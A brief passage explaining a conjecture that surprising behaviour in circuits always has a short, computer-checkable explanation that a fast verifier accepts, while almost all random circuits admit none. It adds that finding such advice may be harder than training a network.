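If none of them does for a particular circuit, that would be an astonishing coincidence unless the circuit's structure explained it. The conjecture is that a reasonably short piece of advice always lets a fast checking program recognise such a circuit, while for 99% of random circuits no advice would make the program accept. If that is right, this kind of surprising behaviour always has a reason that a computer can check. Someone would still have to find the advice, and the conjecture doesn't imply that this is as easy as training the network was.
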